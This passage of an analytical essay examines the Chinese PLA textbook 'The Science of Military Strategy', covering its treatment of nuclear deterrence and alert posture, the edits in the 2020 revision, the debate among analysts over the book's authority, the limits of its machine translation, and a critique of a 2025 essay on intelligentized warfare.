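Network attacks carry a similar danger. On page 228, well after its deterrence chapter, the 2017 edition claims that a network attack can match a nuclear strike in effect, and on the next page it acknowledges the risk of escalation. A government may respond to an attack that does nuclear-scale damage to its power and banking systems as it would to a nuclear attack, but if the claim is exaggerated, the threat deters less than the edition assumes. The 2020 chapter also describes networks as so interconnected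 that touching one part can disturb the whole, so even the small peacetime attacks discussed in the 2015 edition might not stay small.

Jamming early-warning systems is probably the most dangerous method in the table. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review stated that Washington might consider using nuclear weapons after a major non-nuclear attack on its warning systems or nuclear command. In a conventional crisis, a Chinese officer might intend the jamming as a signal, but American commanders might fear that it was clearing the way for a nuclear strike. CNA found that Chinese writers want deterrence to produce lasting strategic stability, which they usually define as neither side having an incentive to escalate to nuclear war or engage in an arms race. Jamming could easily work against that aim.

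### Limits on the nuclear force

The 2017 revision puts limits on the growth of China's nuclear force in two places, on pages 130 and 385. Clay and Lee found that the NDU deleted these limits in 2020. China's arsenal was still small at the time. The US Defense Department estimated it at just over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by mid-2024. In the summer of 2021, researchers found large fields of new missile silos in satellite images of northern and western China. In hindsight, the deletion looks like an early sign of the expansion.

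Despite the deletions, the NDU kept some limits. In the 2020 deterrence chapter, it still sums up Chinese thinking as "self-defense, limited, flexible, and effective". It writes that China, as a developing country, cannot and should not enter an arms race with hegemonic powers, and it calls the lesson of the Soviet Union's unrestrained arms spending extremely profound.

The Science of Military Strategy explains that "limited" refers to the quantity of nuclear weapons, that a small force must be of reliable quality, and that officers should emphasize "effective" more than "limited". The nuclear force must be able to retaliate effectively. How many warheads that takes depends on how many would survive a first strike and get past missile defenses, so the required number rises as American defenses and precision weapons improve. A planner could therefore justify a much larger arsenal and still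 call it "limited".

The chapter's general account of nuclear strategy leaves the size of the force similarly open. It describes three levels of deterrence. Maximum deterrence threatens to disarm the opponent with a massive first strike, and minimum deterrence threatens a few cities with a small number of weapons. The middle level is a force "sufficient and effective" for doing unbearable damage. The chapter does not state which level is China's, but it describes the force China is building in nearly the same words, "reasonable and sufficient". This suggests that the authors had the middle level in mind, with no fixed ceiling on numbers.

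The English version gives "self-defense and pre-emptive measures" as the basic principle of Chinese deterrence, which can mislead readers about when China would use force. The Chinese phrase, 后发制人, means gaining the upper hand after the other side has struck first, almost the opposite of preemption. The principle is less restrictive than it sounds, because *The Science of Military Strategy* adds that China may use military means at any time if its territory, national unity or development interests are threatened, and a challenge to national unity need not be an armed attack.

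### Alert posture in the AMS and NDU books

The AMS's 2013 SMS is more specific about when China would launch its nuclear weapons. Gregory Kulacki, an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, translated the relevant passage in 2016. It says that once China had confirmed an enemy nuclear launch, it could fire back before the warheads arrived, if the conditions were right and it was necessary. The 2013 SMS says this would be consistent with China's policy of not using nuclear weapons first and would save the missile force from heavy losses.

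The NDU's 2020 deterrence chapter has no comparable passage. It discusses moving nuclear weapons and raising readiness as ways to put pressure on an opponent, whereas the AMS book is concerned with keeping enough missiles to retaliate. The NDU's book may cover the subject elsewhere, most likely in the chapter on the Rocket Force, so the two institutions need not disagree. The older AMS book has been the better guide to later developments on this question. The US Defense Department has since reported that China is developing what it calls an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which is close to what the AMS book described.

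A force that would launch on warning has to rely on its radars and satellites. If the PLA adopts the launch-on-warning posture in the AMS's book and an opponent uses the NDU's sixth method against it, jamming China's early-warning systems, Chinese commanders would have minutes to decide whether the interference was a signal or the start of an attack.

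## How much authority analysts give the books

The books' standing partly determines whether their lists of deterrence methods or passages on nuclear alert indicate what the PLA would do. In *The Science of Military Strategy* (2007), a review of the English version of the AMS's 2001 book, Andrew Erickson gave readers reason to take the book seriously: its two editors, both major generals, advised the Central Military Commission and the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership, and could shape strategy. But he also gave them reason to be wary. The AMS had translated the book itself and clearly wanted foreigners to read it, so he advised them to consider what message it was meant to send.

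### The debate from 2015 to 2022

Joe McReynolds judged the authority of the AMS's book mainly by how the PLA produces it. He warned in China Brief in April 2015 that officers publish a great deal about information warfare and that many speak only for themselves. A text that dozens of senior authors have vetted is better evidence of the PLA's views. Hawkish theorists had long argued that a state could attack civilian infrastructure through networks fairly freely. Given the vetting, McReynolds thought the idea's appearance in the AMS's 2013 SMS suggested that these theorists were gaining influence.

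That inference depends on how good the vetting was. A committee may approve an idea because nobody objects strongly, or agree on a sentence that its members understand differently. Still, the 2013 Science of Military Strategy openly reported disagreements among colleagues about cyber deterrence, so the process did not hide every dispute.

In December 2015, Kania thought the AMS's text might be more authoritative than the NDU's, because the AMS has a more direct role in formulating strategy. She left open whether the two books compete or complement each other. In a 2016 article in China Brief, she called the NDU's edition "perhaps reasonably influential" and warned against taking either book as an official statement of strategy or doctrine.

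The AMS is closer to the people who make strategy, which is a good reason to prefer it on what the Commission has decided. That closeness matters less for what officers learn, since senior officers study at the NDU. Joel Wuthnow, writing in China Brief in 2021, values the NDU's books as a record of what the leaders of military education want officers to know, and thinks the authors probably also drew on non-public documents.

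PLA contacts have suggested that the NDU has taken over work on strategy from the AMS. If so, Kania's ranking would no longer apply to new books on the subject. But the evidence for this is thin. The AMS published its first two editions 14 years apart and its third 12 years later, so 13 years without a new edition since 2013 don't indicate that it has given up the subject.

Marcus Clay and Roderick Lee were more skeptical in their January 2022 study note. They regard the books as approved narratives that have passed through censorship and are partly aimed at foreign readers, and they consider the books' influence on PLA officers almost impossible to assess. They have a point about influence. Earlier editions were on the NDU's curriculum, but outsiders cannot tell whether an instructor builds a course around a chapter or barely mentions it. Senior students presumably also have classified material,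 which may matter more to them than books on public sale.

Wuthnow's view and theirs can be reconciled, because writers who have read secret guidelines could reveal them, so their manuscripts need to be censored. The two views differ mostly on how much useful information is left after censorship.

### The 2020 revision as a test

The NDU's August 2020 revision provides some evidence, because analysts can compare it with the 2017 text. Clay and Lee count over 1,200 edits, more than two and a half per page. Most must be small, since the book's structure and length barely changed. Wuthnow did not think the revision amounted to a fundamental rethinking of China's strategy.

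The postscript says the book was meant to keep up with the shift from informationization to intelligentization and to reflect recent military reforms. It also mentions the new strategic guidelines, which the Commission adopted in 2019. The table shows some of the main changes Wuthnow found in the Chinese text.

| Subject | 2017 revision | 2020 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Basic operational form | Integrated joint operations | Multi-domain integrated joint operations (pp. 264–267) |
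| Types of war operation | Eight | Ten, with strategic reconnaissance and early warning (pp. 217–219) and maritime maneuver operations (pp. 233–234) added |
| Wartime political work | No section in the war-planning chapter | New section (from p. 212) |
| Navy equipment | Mechanized and informationized systems | "Intelligentized equipment" as a further requirement (p. 367) |
| Joint logistics | No chapter | New chapter |
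| People's Armed Police | Chapter written before the main reforms of the force | Rewritten chapter, including the coast guard's role (p. 430) |

The new operational form is the best evidence that *The Science of Military Strategy* follows official thinking closely. The book describes it as an "advanced stage" of joint operations, in which forces coordinate closely on land, at sea, in the air, in space, in cyberspace, across the electromagnetic spectrum and in the "cognitive domain", roughly what people perceive and believe. NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defense ministry, noted in its 2022 report on China that Xi had called for an "all-domain operations capability" at the Party congress of October 2017. The NDU had published its previous revision five months before that speech.

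NIDS listed multi-domain integrated joint operations among the concepts that the PLA was still researching, although the NDU textbook had already presented it as the new basic form of operations. The textbook may have reflected a decision that was not yet public, or it may have preceded one. The government did not confirm the previous form, integrated joint operations, until its 2010 defense white paper, even though that form dated back to the 2004 guideline. Official silence is therefore weak evidence that the new form had not been adopted, and for a while a textbook may be the best public evidence of such a change.

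The PLA's joint doctrine could settle the matter, but it is secret. CNA's *The PLA's New Joint Doctrine* says the PLA adopted new guidelines for joint operations on 7 November 2020, about three months after the textbook appeared. The PLA announced the guidelines with great fanfare but did not release them, and CNA did not expect it to. Analysts who call the textbook "doctrine" risk confusing it with these guidelines.

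The additions on naval warfare are fairly frank. They describe maritime maneuver operations as joint operations to control important sea areas and passages, rather far from home and very hard to support. The text names no location, but Wuthnow infers that the PLA is preparing for combat farther from China's coasts and expects several services to take part. The police chapter calls for the coast guard to protect China's rights in the far seas as well as enforce the law in the near seas.

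Other edits fit the censorship argument better. Clay and Lee found less detail on sensitive subjects, and the NDU removed the book's stated limits on the nuclear force, its admission of a gap in capabilities and its warning about technology traps. An institution worried about what foreigners might learn could well make these cuts.

The cuts are harder to explain as an attempt to reassure foreigners, because an editor with that aim would have kept the nuclear limits. They might instead be meant to signal strength, but if both reassuring and threatening edits count as messages to foreigners, the theory that the edits are such messages explains very little. The new section on political work also seems to be mainly for Chinese officers. Most of its chapter could apply to any armed forces, but this section covers the Party's work in the PLA's own operations, including unifying soldiers' thinking,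 keeping Party organizations working in combat and controlling military news. Foreign readers may be a secondary audience, but this material seems poorly suited to them.

### What a changed word can show

Clay and Lee's comparison also includes much smaller edits, such as the NDU's change from "control" a crisis to "manage and control" it. An analyst could take this to mean that the NDU had become more modest about what China could achieve. A state that controls a crisis decides how far it goes, while one that manages it may accept that the crisis will last and that the other side has a say. A more suspicious analyst might conclude that the NDU had become more willing to keep a crisis going at a level that suited China.

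The wording may have a more mundane explanation. "Manage and control" (管控) is a stock phrase among Chinese officials, and diplomats regularly use it for disagreements with the United States. The specialist who updated the passage may have used it without thinking, or the drafting team may have wanted consistent wording.

In Wuthnow's list of chapters in China Brief, the chapter on crises has the same title in both revisions, with the ordinary word for "handling" (处理). If the team had adopted a new theory of crises, it could easily have changed that title. A later chapter on the course of a war keeps "control" (控制) in its title, so the team plainly had not given up the old word in general.

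The edit shows that someone at the NDU preferred the longer phrase by 2020 and that the team accepted it. An analyst would need more evidence to show a change in thinking, such as new advice about what a commander should do in a crisis, or a speech in which a senior leader explains the phrase. The PLA's behavior in a real crisis would still be much better evidence of how it handles one.

Small edits can still matter. In 2015 it was made public that "under the conditions of" had been removed from the description of future wars. This was important because the wording was in the Commission's own guideline and PLA researchers explained what the change meant. The NDU's *Science of Military Strategy* likewise explains why "multi-domain" was added before "integrated joint operations" and spends about four pages on the new form. Nothing comparable is known for "manage and control".

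Omissions need similar care, because a book can be out of date by the time it is published. The PLA founded its Joint Logistic Support Force in September 2016, which Wuthnow thinks was too late for the May 2017 revision to include a chapter on it. It would have been wrong to read the missing chapter as a sign that the NDU did not care about logistics.

### The English translation of the 2020 revision

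Most people who cite the NDU's textbook in English cite the 2020 revision, mainly because it is the one they can read. The China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI) put a free, full translation online in January 2022 as part of its *In Their Own Words* series. On the translation's page, CASI calls the book "a capstone document on PRC's current military strategy". Clay and Lee published their doubts through CASI in the same week, but the page does not include their warning.

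CASI does warn on the page that it used its own automated translation engine and expected "inconsistencies and errors". It had more help with the AMS's 2013 book, and it thanks teams from the China Maritime Studies Institute, Project Everest and BluePath Labs on the page for that translation, *PLA's Science of Military Strategy (2013)*.

A machine-assisted translation is good enough to show what a chapter covers, but risky for arguments about wording. An engine may translate both 控制 and 管控 as "control", which would hide the edit discussed above, or translate one Chinese term in two ways, which would create a difference the original lacks. Counting English words is also unreliable because 智能化 can become "intelligent", "smart" or "intelligentized". One English version of the deterrence chapter turned a phrase about responding to an attack into one about preemption.

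The translation also affects how people see the earlier editions. Someone who uses the 2020 text to describe what the NDU taught in 2015 or 2017 will miss passages the university later removed, including those in which it told officers in 2017 how far behind they were. The NDU of those years will then seem more confident than it was.

### Mayer's essay of 2025 and the lack of a newer edition

Mayer, a doctoral student in business administration who writes about military innovation, relied on the 2020 revision in an October 2025 essay. He argues that the book codifies intelligentized warfare as the PLA's "dominant paradigm" of future conflict and serves as a roadmap for its development. He also believes the book strengthens the case for American and Japanese programs already under way, including the US military's plan to connect its sensors and weapons in one command network. If defense planners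 take his reading seriously, the textbook's status could affect what their governments buy.

*The Science of Military Strategy* partly supports the description of intelligentization as the "dominant paradigm," but the phrase goes too far because the book describes a transition. It calls the shift to intelligentization a major trend, and the subject now appears in most of the chapters on the services. But its discussion of the characteristics of modern war is still about informationized local wars, whose "intelligentized features" are "becoming steadily more apparent" (p. 185).

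Some of Mayer's other claims do not rest on the book. He writes that it opens the door to speculation about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, and that Chinese thinking treats AGI as an extension of intelligentization rather than an ethical dilemma. His source for the second point is a Chinese journal article from 2024. Because the article was published four years after the book, it cannot show what the NDU's authors meant, though it may show how some Chinese authors think now.

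Mayer also claims that the NDU sees AI as a way to speed up centralized decisions, not to give junior commanders more freedom. He cites a 2022 work by Fravel, but the only item by Fravel in his reference list has a different date and the title of Fravel's comparison of the AMS's 2001 and 2013 books. That comparison could not support a statement about a book from 2020. The claim may well be right, given how much the Party values control, but Mayer gives no page numbers for the textbook, so readers would have to find the passage themselves.

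Mayer's argument about ideology has a similar gap. He infers from the Party's leadership of the PLA that Chinese military AI may have ideological filters in its training data or outputs. The 2020 revision does stress Party control in wartime, but the political work that Wuthnow describes concerns people and news, not software. Mayer is more careful about the PLA's capabilities, expecting no decisive advantage in the short term because export controls limit its access to advanced chips and its organization is slow to adapt.

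He treated a five-year-old textbook as current, and there is no public sign of a newer one from either institution. The NDU first revised its text after two years and again after three more, but no revision is known from the more than six years since. The breakup of the Strategic Support Force in 2024 and the purge of senior officers would have given any drafting team good reasons to wait. The NDU may also have a new edition that it does not sell to the public. But long gaps are not unusual for PLA textbooks. When Wuthnow wrote in 2021, the latest edition of the NDU's *Science of Campaigns*, its main text on the level of war below strategy, was already 15 years old.
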